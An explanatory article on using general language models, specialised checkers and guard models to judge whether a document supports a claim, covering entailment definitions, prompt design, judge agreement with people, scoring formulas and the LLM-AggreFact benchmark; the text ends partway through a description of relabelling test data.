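# Language models as zero-shot fact-checkers, compared with specialised checkers and safety-trained models

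## What it means to check a claim against a document

When language models summarise articles, answer questions from retrieved documents or draft reports, some of the sentences they write have no basis in those documents. A common remedy is to run a program afterwards that takes one sentence and one document and judges whether the document supports the sentence. Researchers call this check factual consistency, faithfulness, attribution or grounded factuality, among other names. A general-purpose language model can do it *zero-shot*, with only an instruction in the prompt, or *few-shot*, with a handful of worked examples added. Developers have also trained small models solely for this check, and some safety filters now screen for unsupported claims along with other faults.

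### The task and its verdicts

Call the statement under test the *claim*, and the text it must rest on the *grounding document*. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small models built for this job, writes the task as a function of the two:

$$M(D, c) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here D is the grounding document and c is the claim. An output of 1 means "supported" and 0 means "unsupported". When there are several documents, the claim counts as supported if M returns 1 for at least one of them.

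The formula works only if one document can settle the claim and the claim makes sense on its own. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives "He was 25 years old" as an example of a sentence that doesn't make sense on its own. Before anyone can check it, someone has to expand it into a statement about George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out. A claim that contains several facts needs support for all of them, so Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, counted answers such as "mostly consistent" as a no.

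A short news item used as an example in *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the verdicts. In it, Apple's shares have reached a record, briefly valuing the company at $900 billion, after strong international sales pushed its results above Wall Street's forecasts. The three claims below can be checked against this item.

| Claim | Relation to the document | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
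| Apple's stock hit a record that valued the company at $900 billion. | Follows from it | Supported |
| Apple's shares fell sharply and took its value below $600 billion. | Contradicted | Unsupported |
| Demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets helped drive the record. | Absent | Unsupported |

The iPhone claim is troublesome because it fits well with "strong international sales" and may be true, but the item mentions neither the phone nor emerging markets. Bergeron and colleagues call it an *extrinsic hallucination* and the claim about falling shares an *intrinsic* one, then merge both into a single label. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used the same terms, but it defined an intrinsic hallucination as one that misuses material from the document, whether or not the document contradicts the result. One example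 is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London by combining names and offices from an article that does not confirm it. Because the two papers define the terms differently, "contradicted" and "absent" are safer.

Researchers usually merge refuted and neutral claims into one class. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of existing test sets, treats both as inconsistent, and *MiniCheck* drops the separate class for contradictions because they are rare in its test data. *VERISCORE* (2024) examined 80 claims from answers by GPT-4o, half of them unsupported by the search results, and found no direct evidence against any of the unsupported ones. The search results lacked some part of the claim, or the link between its parts. The sample is small and search snippets are thin evidence, so the proportion of contradicted claims could be different with full documents.

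Two verdicts, supported and unsupported, are enough for an editor deciding whether a sentence can stay, but not for estimating how often a model is wrong. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a model write out its encyclopedic knowledge and then verifies the result, therefore uses three verdicts (supported, refuted, insufficient). Its prompt forbids treating a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. Without that rule, according to the paper, a naive judge confuses missing evidence with refutation and inflates the rate of false claims.

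### Support and truth

A verdict of "supported" means that if the document is true, so is the claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) defines entailment this way. The verdict doesn't establish whether the document is true, though the word "fact-checking" tends to obscure this. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for the whole process of establishing whether a claim is true, including finding evidence in trustworthy sources. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes that process from its own task of testing statements against a single source "without guarantee that the information is true".

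A false document can support a false claim. In an example from *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018), a reader may justifiably infer from "The moon is made of green cheese" that the moon is made of cheese, without having to believe either. Rashkin and colleagues test support separately from truth by putting "According to P" in front of the claim, where P is the source passage, and asking whether a hearer would affirm the whole statement. They leave the quality of the source to another measure. VitaminC, one of the datasets in *TRUE*, makes a similar separation using Wikipedia's edit history. Its annotators took a sentence from before and after a factual revision and wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes, so the correct verdict on the same claim depends on which version it is checked against.

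True claims can also lack support. Maynez and colleagues describe a summary that correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentions the year. They had three annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. Of the summaries by BBC journalists, 76.9% contained wording that all three annotators marked as unsupported. The rates for four summarisation systems of the time ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%. The journalists' rate was high partly because they wrote these sentences as introductions, often with details that the rest of the article lacks.

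The similarity does not extend to truth. The researchers presumed, without checking, that the journalists' sentences were factual, whereas more than 90% of the machines' extrinsic additions were wrong. Missing support was thus a strong sign of error in a sentence written by a 2020 summariser, but probably a very weak one in a sentence written by a journalist. How far a verdict of "unsupported" should count against a claim's truth depends on who or what produced the claim, and a checker given only the document and the claim lacks that information.

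### Entailment, background knowledge and memory

The checker has to detect *textual entailment*. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), a set of competition guidelines, gives the standard definition, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This is looser than strict logical implication, which would work badly here because a contradiction implies every sentence, so a document that contradicted itself once would support any claim.

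Korman and colleagues think the standard definition still includes some hypotheses that the text doesn't entail and excludes some that it does. Someone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle will reasonably infer that he most likely lost, but the text doesn't establish who won. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" entails that Charles has no extreme fear of bathing, but hardly any reader would think to infer this. Under their revision, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring the hypothesis itself, not just that it is probably true. This matters for the iPhone claim above, because a reader might well judge it likely, and that could be enough to pass it under the looser definition.

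Both definitions let the reader use some background knowledge. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" only for a reader who knows that Paris is in France. Rashkin and colleagues give a harder example, in which a passage lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To accept the claim, the reader must add the figures and know that these three films make up the trilogy. NIST's rule is that the text and background knowledge together may entail the hypothesis, "but knowledge alone cannot".

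That rule separates checking a document from answering from memory. A language model retains a great deal from its training, and this *remembered knowledge* lets it answer many questions "closed book", with no document present. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a public ranking of models on this task, explicitly excludes closed-book accuracy. Remembered knowledge can cause errors when a model checks a claim against a document. A model that remembers the date of the London election could pass the claim about 2016 for that reason alone, and the verdict would be a mistake even though the claim is true.

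Nobody has drawn a sharp line between the background knowledge a checker may use and the remembered facts it may not. Korman and colleagues let the line depend on the readership. On their account, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails that Rudd is from New Zealand if the readers are New Zealanders, who know the city, but perhaps not for others. This helps less with a language model, whose knowledge matches that of no particular readership. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) set a stricter policy for *FEVER*, a large set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. They told annotators that a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since people may hold two citizenships and annotators should not use their own world knowledge. But the existence of dual citizenship is itself world knowledge, so the ruling relies on what it forbids. If the only verdicts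 are "supported" and "unsupported", the Shakira claim is unsupported either way, which is a practical argument for merging "contradicted" with "absent".

### From entailment contests to prompts

Contests in recognising textual entailment began in 2005 with pairs of short text fragments. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) supplied a larger set of sentence pairs, labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, for training neural networks. FEVER then added the task of finding evidence. Its annotators wrote 185,445 claims, many by altering facts from Wikipedia, and classified each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Thorne and colleagues' system correctly labelled 50.91% of test claims, compared with about 33% for guessing, and 31.87% when it also had to produce the correct evidence.

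Research on summarisation gave the task its present form, in which the checker is given the document and only has to decide whether it supports the claim. Models trained on the older data did badly at this. Kryściński and colleagues took one model trained on entailment pairs and another trained on FEVER, and tested both on summary sentences they had labelled by hand. With supported and unsupported sentences weighted equally, both scored about 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then created training data from sentences in news articles. They made correct variants by translating the sentences into another language and back, and incorrect ones by swapping names, numbers or pronouns or by inserting a negation. FactCC, the model trained on this data, scored 74%.

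*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) instead attributed the failures to input length, because entailment models had learned from single sentences and then had to read whole documents. Its method split both document and summary into sentences, scored the pairs with an entailment model and combined the scores. This gave 74.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught) on a benchmark of six datasets. The two results do not show which method is better, because the test sets differ, but they suggest that the early failures came from a mismatch between training and use, which either new data or a new way of feeding in the text could fix.

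In March 2023, Luo and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, without any task-specific training. They gave it an article and a summary, defined a consistent summary as one the article fully supports, and asked whether this summary was consistent, yes or no. It did better than earlier methods on most of the datasets, but it tended to answer yes when the summary shared a lot of wording with the article.

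### Three kinds of model and how developers train them

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. *Instruction tuning* then trains it on instructions paired with good responses, so that it follows a prompt instead of just continuing the text. *Safety training* teaches the model to refuse or correct harmful content. *Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, to make answers like the better one more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for this. These stages overlap, since developers often use preference pairs for safety training.

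A *general model* is an instruction-tuned model not trained specifically to check claims. One example is GPT-3.5, which Luo and colleagues used in their experiment. Its training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older form of preference training in which the reward comes from people's judgements of answers. Most publicly available general models have also had safety training.

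A *specialised checker* is a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on documents paired with claims and verdicts, and its only task is to decide whether a document supports a claim. Two of the *MiniCheck* models, for instance, were fine-tuned on about 35,000 such examples, 14,000 of them synthetic and the rest from an existing entailment dataset. Bergeron and colleagues used preference training instead. A large model and a very small one each wrote a verdict with a justification for the same document and claim, and the large model's answer was treated as the better one. After filtering out doubtful cases, they had 75,360 pairs, which they used to train a checker with 4 billion parameters. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation, is related to DPO but does not need a second, reference copy of the model. None of the pairs concerned harm, so preference training is not the same as safety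 training.

A *guard model* is fine-tuned to judge whether a prompt or a response breaks a set of safety criteria. Developers usually run it alongside a general model to filter both. Some guard models also check whether a response is supported by its sources. IBM's Granite Guardian, for example, can give a yes-or-no judgement on whether an answer departs from the retrieved documents. Guard models differ from safety-trained general models in that they have learned to classify harmful content in other systems' text rather than to avoid producing it.

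*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes AlignScore, a specialised checker from 2023, as a model that measures the alignment of information between two texts and is trained on examples with labels such as "aligned", "contradict" and "neutral". This is a different use of the word from the one in AI safety, where "alignment" refers to whether a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. A high AlignScore means that a claim agrees with its document, and a model that is misaligned in the safety sense can write such a claim just as easily.

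## Asking a general language model for a verdict

A general model needs no extra training to check claims, but someone has to turn a response into questions it can answer. The usual procedure is to split the response into claims, reword any claim that makes no sense on its own, supply the document, define the labels, ask for a verdict and convert the model's output into a decision. The choices made at each step can change the verdict.

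### Splitting the response

Suppose a model summarises the news item about Apple's record share price like this: "Apple's shares hit a record. It was briefly worth $900 billion, thanks to demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets. What a week!" As before, the item supports every factual statement except the one about the iPhone.

A checker can judge this response as a whole, sentence by sentence, or claim by claim. If it judges the whole response, it fails it without showing an editor why. If it judges each sentence, it fails the second one even though half of it is right. Only splitting the response into single claims isolates the part about the iPhone. Seo, Han and colleagues note in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) that some evaluation systems stop at sentences, while others check "atomic" claims, which state one fact each.

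How finely a response is split may also affect whether the checker notices an error. The best evidence comes from FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark in which models answer requests about a supplied document and other models, called judges, decide whether the document supports every claim in the answer. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven judge prompts on 402 responses that people had already labelled. With a prompt that asked for a single verdict on the whole response, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 95% of the ungrounded responses and GPT-4o passed 94%. When the judge had to label every sentence and quote evidence for it, the figures fell to 56% and 32%.

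Splitting can't take all the credit, because the sentence-by-sentence prompt also told the judge to be strict. It had a cost too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 34% of ungrounded responses instead of 73%, but it rejected 35% of the grounded ones instead of 7%. Some increase of this kind follows from the arithmetic, since one rejected sentence fails the whole response. If a judge wrongly rejects a supported sentence with probability *e*, and its errors are independent, then it rejects a fully grounded response of *n* sentences with probability

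$$1-(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 3% and ten sentences, this comes to 26%.

### Making each claim readable on its own

A checker can't verify a statement like "It was briefly worth $900 billion" without knowing what "it" is. This problem is common in the standard test sets. Seo and colleagues drew statements from 14 of them and had Llama 3.1 405B read each one without its document and decide whether anyone could verify it as written. They discarded about 42%, including "This is not considered overpopulation." The filter removed 85 of 100 statements sampled from one test set and 6 of 100 from another. They had told the model to reject a statement if in doubt, so 42% probably overestimates how many are unusable.

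The usual remedy is to rewrite the claim, here by replacing "it" with "Apple". Another is to keep the wording and show the checker the surrounding response. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) did this in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, where they checked claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. Their judges could use the surrounding text to work out what a pronoun meant, but never as evidence, because a response could then be used to support its own claims. If the response was about the "iPhone 15" and the video only mentioned a phone, the judges had to call the claim unverifiable.

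### Supplying the document

A verdict covers only the text the checker receives. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello supplied each video's transcript, title, description and upload date, but not its footage. They later gave one judge the videos as well, for 997 claims chosen so that about half had originally passed. This time 62.6% passed, which suggests some of the missing evidence had been on screen.

It is sometimes better to give the model less text. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models can tell when a legal citation doesn't support the statement attached to it. When the citation named a page, Verma supplied only that page, because a lawyer who cites page 105 is claiming that the support is there. A model given the whole decision could find support elsewhere and miss the error.

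### Defining the labels

The main sentence-by-sentence prompt in FACTS Grounding has four labels: supported, unsupported, contradictory, and a label for sentences that need no support, such as greetings and opinions. Applied to single claims, they give these verdicts on the Apple summary:

| Claim after splitting and rewording | Label | With two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's shares hit a record. | Supported | Supported |
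| Apple was briefly worth $900 billion. | Supported | Supported |
| Demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets drove Apple's value to $900 billion. | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| What a week! | Needs no support | Not checked |

If the summary had said that the shares fell, the label would have been "contradictory". Seo and colleagues asked for three labels, then merged the ones for contradicted and absent claims. This keeps the distinction available to anyone who wants it, and the two-way score doesn't change if the model confuses the two.

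A label for partial support is riskier. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines how well models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, and its judges chose between full, partial and no support. One judge rated 39% of Claude Opus 5's claims as fully supported and 99.5% as at least partly supported. Another judge's figures were 30% and 95.5%. Anyone who reduces these labels to two has to count partly supported claims as either supported or unsupported, and that decision affects the result far more here than the choice of judge.

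The verdict also depends on how the prompt defines "supported". Two of the FACTS prompts were nearly identical, but one included instructions to be very strict, to accept only excerpts that fully entail the sentence, and to use world knowledge only where it is truly trivial. With the stricter prompt, GPT-4o passed 32% of ungrounded responses instead of 53%, and rejected 17% of grounded ones instead of 12%. The other two judges' results shifted in the same direction.

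### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Seo and colleagues had models reason, restate the claim and then give a label in square brackets. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello asked for the answer first, then a one-sentence reason. A reason given after the verdict helps a person check it but can't improve it, although some recent models reason internally before they write anything.

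The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Verma tested whether GPT-5.4 could catch citations in which Verma had changed only the page number, first with reasoning off and then with it set to high. Reasoning raised the share caught from 48.5% to 59.8% in court opinions and from 64.0% to 82.0% in legal briefs, while false alarms fell slightly in both sets. By contrast, a small checker that Seo and colleagues had trained to answer with or without reasoning scored 83.8 both ways. The whole-response prompt in FACTS Grounding asked the judge to think step by step, and the judge still accepted nearly everything. Reasoning probably helps most when a passage is on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim. It can also lead a model to override the document, a problem better covered with the effects of safety training.

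### Reading off the answer

The simplest program looks for the label in the output and discards the rest. Some providers also return the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model could have written next. If the answer is a single word, these probabilities give a score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

A user can then set the threshold for accepting "yes" above 50%. If the model reasons before answering, however, the score depends on that reasoning, which may already have determined the answer.

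Methods that rely on token probabilities are becoming less widely available. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned these probabilities and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so OpenAI's GPT models are the only leading family that still offers them. The alternative is to have the model state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Models have tended to overstate their confidence, so Hsiao warned the model about this and had it argue for "true", then for "false", before deciding.

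Hsiao tested this on 2,700 claims from nine of the datasets in the AggreFact collection. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points. Newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy under the longer prompt, but older ones such as GPT-4o lost a significant amount. Hsiao also found that stated confidence now works better than token probabilities on recent GPT models. That comparison used ratings of summaries, including their coherence and relevance, so the result may not hold for checking claims.

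### Adding worked examples

Most studies of general models as checkers have used zero-shot prompts. Seo and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and early 2025, both zero-shot and with the same nine worked examples, three for each of the study's three labels. They took the examples from an existing entailment dataset and from synthetic claims that draw on several documents. Large models drafted the reasoning in the examples, and the researchers then checked and refined it. The scores below are macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported claims. The researchers had removed ambiguous claims and labelling errors from the test set.

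| Model | Zero-shot | Nine examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |

One table in the paper gives Qwen2.5 32B a few-shot score of 81.2, the same as its zero-shot score. This looks like a mistake, because the appendix gives 83.9, and four other sets of nine examples produced scores between 83.5 and 84.7. The choice of examples also made little difference for the other three models the researchers retested.

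Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because no instruction can anticipate all the borderline cases. Their zero-shot prompt said that the document need not state the claim explicitly but should strongly imply it. This doesn't settle whether a betting company has apologised when it deletes an offensive tweet and says, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant," or whether a figure of 1000.3 in the document supports a claim of 1000. It also leaves unclear whether a table of speech sounds strongly implies that a language has the Spanish *ñ* when it lists the phonetic symbol for that sound, since only a reader who knows the symbol can tell. A worked example shows how somebody judged one such case, and a model can apply the same standard to similar cases.

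Part of the gain may have come from the few-shot prompt's different instructions, under which a claim fails if any of its information is missing from the document. That rule is stricter than "strongly implied", and the models did become stricter. On claims the researchers had set aside as ambiguously worded, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 83% to 57% and o1's from 81% to 55%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already strict, accepting 51% of these claims without examples. With examples it accepted 32%, and its macro F1 on the AggreFact part of the test set fell from 88.1 to 86.2. The new prompt may therefore have helped mostly by correcting models that accepted claims too easily. The experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the stricter rule.

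With nine examples, o1's score rose on Hover, a test set whose claims require facts from several documents, but fell on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data. Seo and colleagues think CoverBench's formats are too varied for a few examples to represent.

### How FACTS Grounding chose its judges

Using a general model as a checker means choosing a model and a prompt, and FACTS Grounding is a well-documented example. For its first version, Jacovi and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest macro F1 for each judge model. The sentence-by-sentence prompt scored highest with Gemini 1.5 Pro (71.5) and GPT-4o (69.7), and a different one did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70.2). They averaged the three judges' scores because models rated their own answers about 3% higher than those of other models.

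Raw accuracy would have been a poor measure of a judge. About 87% of the 402 responses were grounded, so a judge that approved everything would have scored about 87%. With one prompt, GPT-4o approved nearly all of them, including 98% of the ungrounded ones, and still scored 84%.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, repeated the exercise for the second version, with newer models, 320 human-rated responses, and two prompts: the original and a slightly modified one. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash (65.3) and GPT-5 (65.2), both with the modified prompt. Their published precision and recall figures make it possible to calculate what each judge let through:

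| Judge | Prompt | Macro F1 | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 61.8 | 72% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | Modified | 65.2 | 32% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Modified | 65.3 | 51% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Original | 63.4 | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Modified | 51.3 | 90% | 5% |

The same small change of prompt made GPT-5 much stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash much more lenient. A prompt that works with one model therefore needs testing again on another, even within the same family. The two chosen judges have almost the same macro F1 but make different mistakes.

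These are weak results for judges that rank other models. The margins are also thin. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original prompt scored 64.9, less than half a point below the top score, a difference well within chance on 320 responses. The researchers picked the best combinations using the same responses they scored them on, so the winning scores are probably slightly too high. The test responses changed between the first version and the second, so the drop from about 70 to 65 doesn't mean that judges got worse. GPT-4o and the two other original judges all scored below 60 on the new responses.

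### How closely judges agree with people

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello report much higher agreement for later models on single claims. They used Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast as judges, and gave each the same zero-shot prompt and seven labels, one for supported claims and six for kinds of failure. Two people labelled samples of the claims as supported or unsupported.

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
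|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

The two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so much of the gap between the two rows may come from differences between the annotators. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that Annotator 1 had accepted. The researchers attribute this to the model's strict use of the label "overstated", which covers claims that turn "some" into "all" or "might" into "is".

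The same strictness shows up in the full set of 11,943 claims. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 flagged 18.7% of claims and Gemini 3 Flash flagged 6.0%. Without the claims labelled "overstated", the figures would be about 7.4% and 5.6%, so most of the disagreement is about how much a supported claim may exaggerate. A prompt could set that limit, but it wouldn't resolve every disagreement. For example, one video said that nail changes in a rare syndrome become less *frequent* from the thumb to the other fingers, and the claim said that they become less *severe*. Grok accepted the claim, Gemini labelled it overstated and GPT-5.2 labelled it unverifiable.

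The agreement figures may not hold for the full set, because both samples contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had passed and flagged, whereas it passed about 95% of the full set. Gemini missed none of the unsupported claims in Annotator 2's sample, but that sample included only about 50 claims that it had passed, so its error rate among passed claims could still be as high as about 6%. In the full set, an error rate that high would mean that Gemini missed about as many unsupported claims as it flagged.

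Finer scales make calibration harder. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two of the authors and three models scored 73 claims from 1 to 5. GPT-5 gave exactly the same score as the first author 56% of the time, about as often as the second author did (58%). Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the first author 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 19%, mainly because they scored higher throughout. Yet all three models ranked the research systems that had produced the claims in the same order as the first author did, so a model can be good enough to compare systems and still be unreliable about any single claim.

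### Recent models on harder claims

Agreement above 90% doesn't extend to claims with subtle errors. Verma put a zero-shot yes-or-no question to 14 model configurations, the latest being GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, every configuration caught at least 93% of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models often accepted a wrong page because it was on the right topic, much as shared wording had misled GPT-3.5 in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

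Some of these misses may not be errors, since a neighbouring page can also support the statement. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. Some labels may therefore be wrong, but too few to explain why a model misses half the errors.

Newer and larger models did not always do better. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged the fewest valid citations (4.1%) but also caught the fewest wrong pages (36.5%). GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages (60.6%) but wrongly flagged 34.9% of valid citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro balanced the two better than either, catching 56.3% of wrong pages and wrongly flagging 11.0% of valid citations. When told to verify support on the cited page itself, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions, but also raised more false alarms.

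There is less evidence on this kind of check for models released since then. *SciTrue* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in checking scientific claims, for which GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were the strongest single models. Adding them to a group of other models raised its accuracy on pairs of claims from 93.5% to 96.2% on the development data. The system also relied on the claims coming in pairs, which an editor checking a single sentence can't do, so this result is weak evidence of how well either model would do alone.

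## Scoring a checker and correcting the test data

A checker's score depends on the formula that turns its verdicts into a number and on the human labels that count as correct. Changing either can change which of two checkers scores higher.

### Formulas for the score

If 90 of 100 claims are supported and 10 are not, a program that answers "supported" every time has an accuracy of 90%. But it misses all 10 unsupported claims, which are the ones an editor would want to catch.

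Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. Let TP be the number of supported claims the checker accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let TN be the number of unsupported claims it catches and FP the number it lets through. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The program above accepts 90 of 90 supported claims and catches 0 of 10 unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

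Macro F1 also gives the two classes equal weight, but it takes into account how often each verdict is right when the checker gives it:

$$\text{macro F1}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}+\frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

For the same program, the first fraction is 94.7% and the second is zero, so its macro F1 is 47.4%.

Unlike balanced accuracy, macro F1 depends on the mix of supported and unsupported claims. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of supported claims and catches 60% of unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 75% on any mix, but its macro F1 is 70.3% on the 90 supported and 10 unsupported claims above and 74.4% on 50 of each. Macro F1 scores from test sets with different mixes are therefore not directly comparable.

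Both formulas need yes-or-no verdicts, whereas many checkers produce a score that somebody has to cut at a threshold. The ROC curve shows what happens as that threshold moves, by plotting the share of supported claims accepted against the share of unsupported claims accepted. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting half:

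$$\text{AUC}=P(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

The 100 claims form 900 such pairs. The program that treats every claim alike ties on all of them, so it gets 50%. For a checker that only answers yes or no, the AUC equals balanced accuracy.

AUC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing checkers, but a checker with a good AUC can still classify claims poorly at its default threshold. In the tests in *MiniCheck*, a version of the SummaC method of Laban and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 62.1% with the threshold at the middle of its range, and 71.3% when the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each dataset. Its scores separated the claims fairly well, but the default threshold was in the wrong place. The paper's own best model gained only 0.4 points from the same tuning.

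### What LLM-AggreFact contains

Most developers of checkers report results on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. It began as ten existing datasets collected for *MiniCheck*, and its maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Every item has a document, a claim and a human label. The numbers of test claims below come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a paper on a commercial checker that combines the verdicts of several models. The shares of unsupported claims come from *MiniCheck*, which predates the addition of RAGTruth.

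| Dataset | Test claims | Unsupported | What the claims are |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 558 | 10% | Whole summaries of news articles, usually several sentences long |
| AggreFact-XSum | 558 | 49% | Very short news summaries |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 726 | 24% | Sentences from summaries of interviews |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 772 | 19% | Sentences from summaries of city council meetings |
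| WiCE | 358 | 69% | Wikipedia sentences, checked against the pages they cite |
| REVEAL | 1,710 | 77% | Steps in a model's reasoning, checked against Wikipedia |
| ClaimVerify | 1,088 | 27% | Sentences from AI search engines, checked against their citations |
| FactCheck-GPT | 1,566 | 76% | Single facts taken from a model's answers |
| ExpertQA | 3,702 | 20% | Answers to questions from experts in 32 fields |
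| LFQA | 1,911 | 41% | Long answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions |
| RAGTruth | 16,371 | – | Summaries, answers and texts written from structured data |

According to LLM-AggreFact's page, "expert annotators" assigned all the labels. *MiniCheck* gives the annotators' profession only for TofuEval, where they were linguists. The two AggreFact sets draw on nine earlier collections, including those of Kryściński and colleagues and Maynez and colleagues, so a single dataset can mix several teams' standards. Five of the datasets originally had a label for partially supported claims, which *MiniCheck* counts as unsupported.

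The researchers left out HaluEval and SummEdits because models were told to insert the errors in them, and such errors may not resemble natural ones. They also left out FActScore, a set of labelled facts from model-written biographies. Its annotators could consult articles that a checker would not receive, so a label might be right about the person but wrong about whether the document supports the claim. The benchmark is in English, and none of its claims requires combining evidence from widely separated places. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) lists the systems that wrote the claims. The newest language models among them are GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so the benchmark lacks mistakes typical of 2026 models.

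The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy on each of the eleven datasets and then takes the unweighted average. RAGTruth therefore counts for one eleventh of the score, although it supplies 56% of the claims. AggreFact-CNN has about 56 unsupported summaries, and catching one more of them raises a checker's overall average by about 0.08 points, about 13 times as much as catching one more unsupported claim in ExpertQA.

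These few summaries are enough to decide first place. In mid-November 2026, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max had the highest average on the leaderboard, 79.45. Hobbs and Hinson report an average of 79.51 for their own system, which scored 76.45 on AggreFact-CNN, compared with 67.6 for nimble-v4-max. Without that dataset, nimble-v4-max would lead by 80.6 to 79.8.

### Rechecking the labels

All of these scores treat the human labels as correct. Seo and colleagues tested that assumption on a sample of 1,749 items. They drew about 100 from each LLM-AggreFact dataset and added items from SciFact, which has claims about scientific papers, and from the harder Hover and CoverBench. Before the test, they removed claims that nobody could verify as written and balanced the sample so that about half the claims had each label.

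Reading every item would have taken too long, at about four minutes each, so the researchers had language models pick out the suspicious ones:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) each gave a zero-shot verdict with reasoning. For about 40% of the items, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o mini then judged the reasoning in three separate passes. It asked whether the reasoning covered the whole claim, whether it led to the stated verdict and whether each step was sound. Only items that passed all three went further, which left 344.
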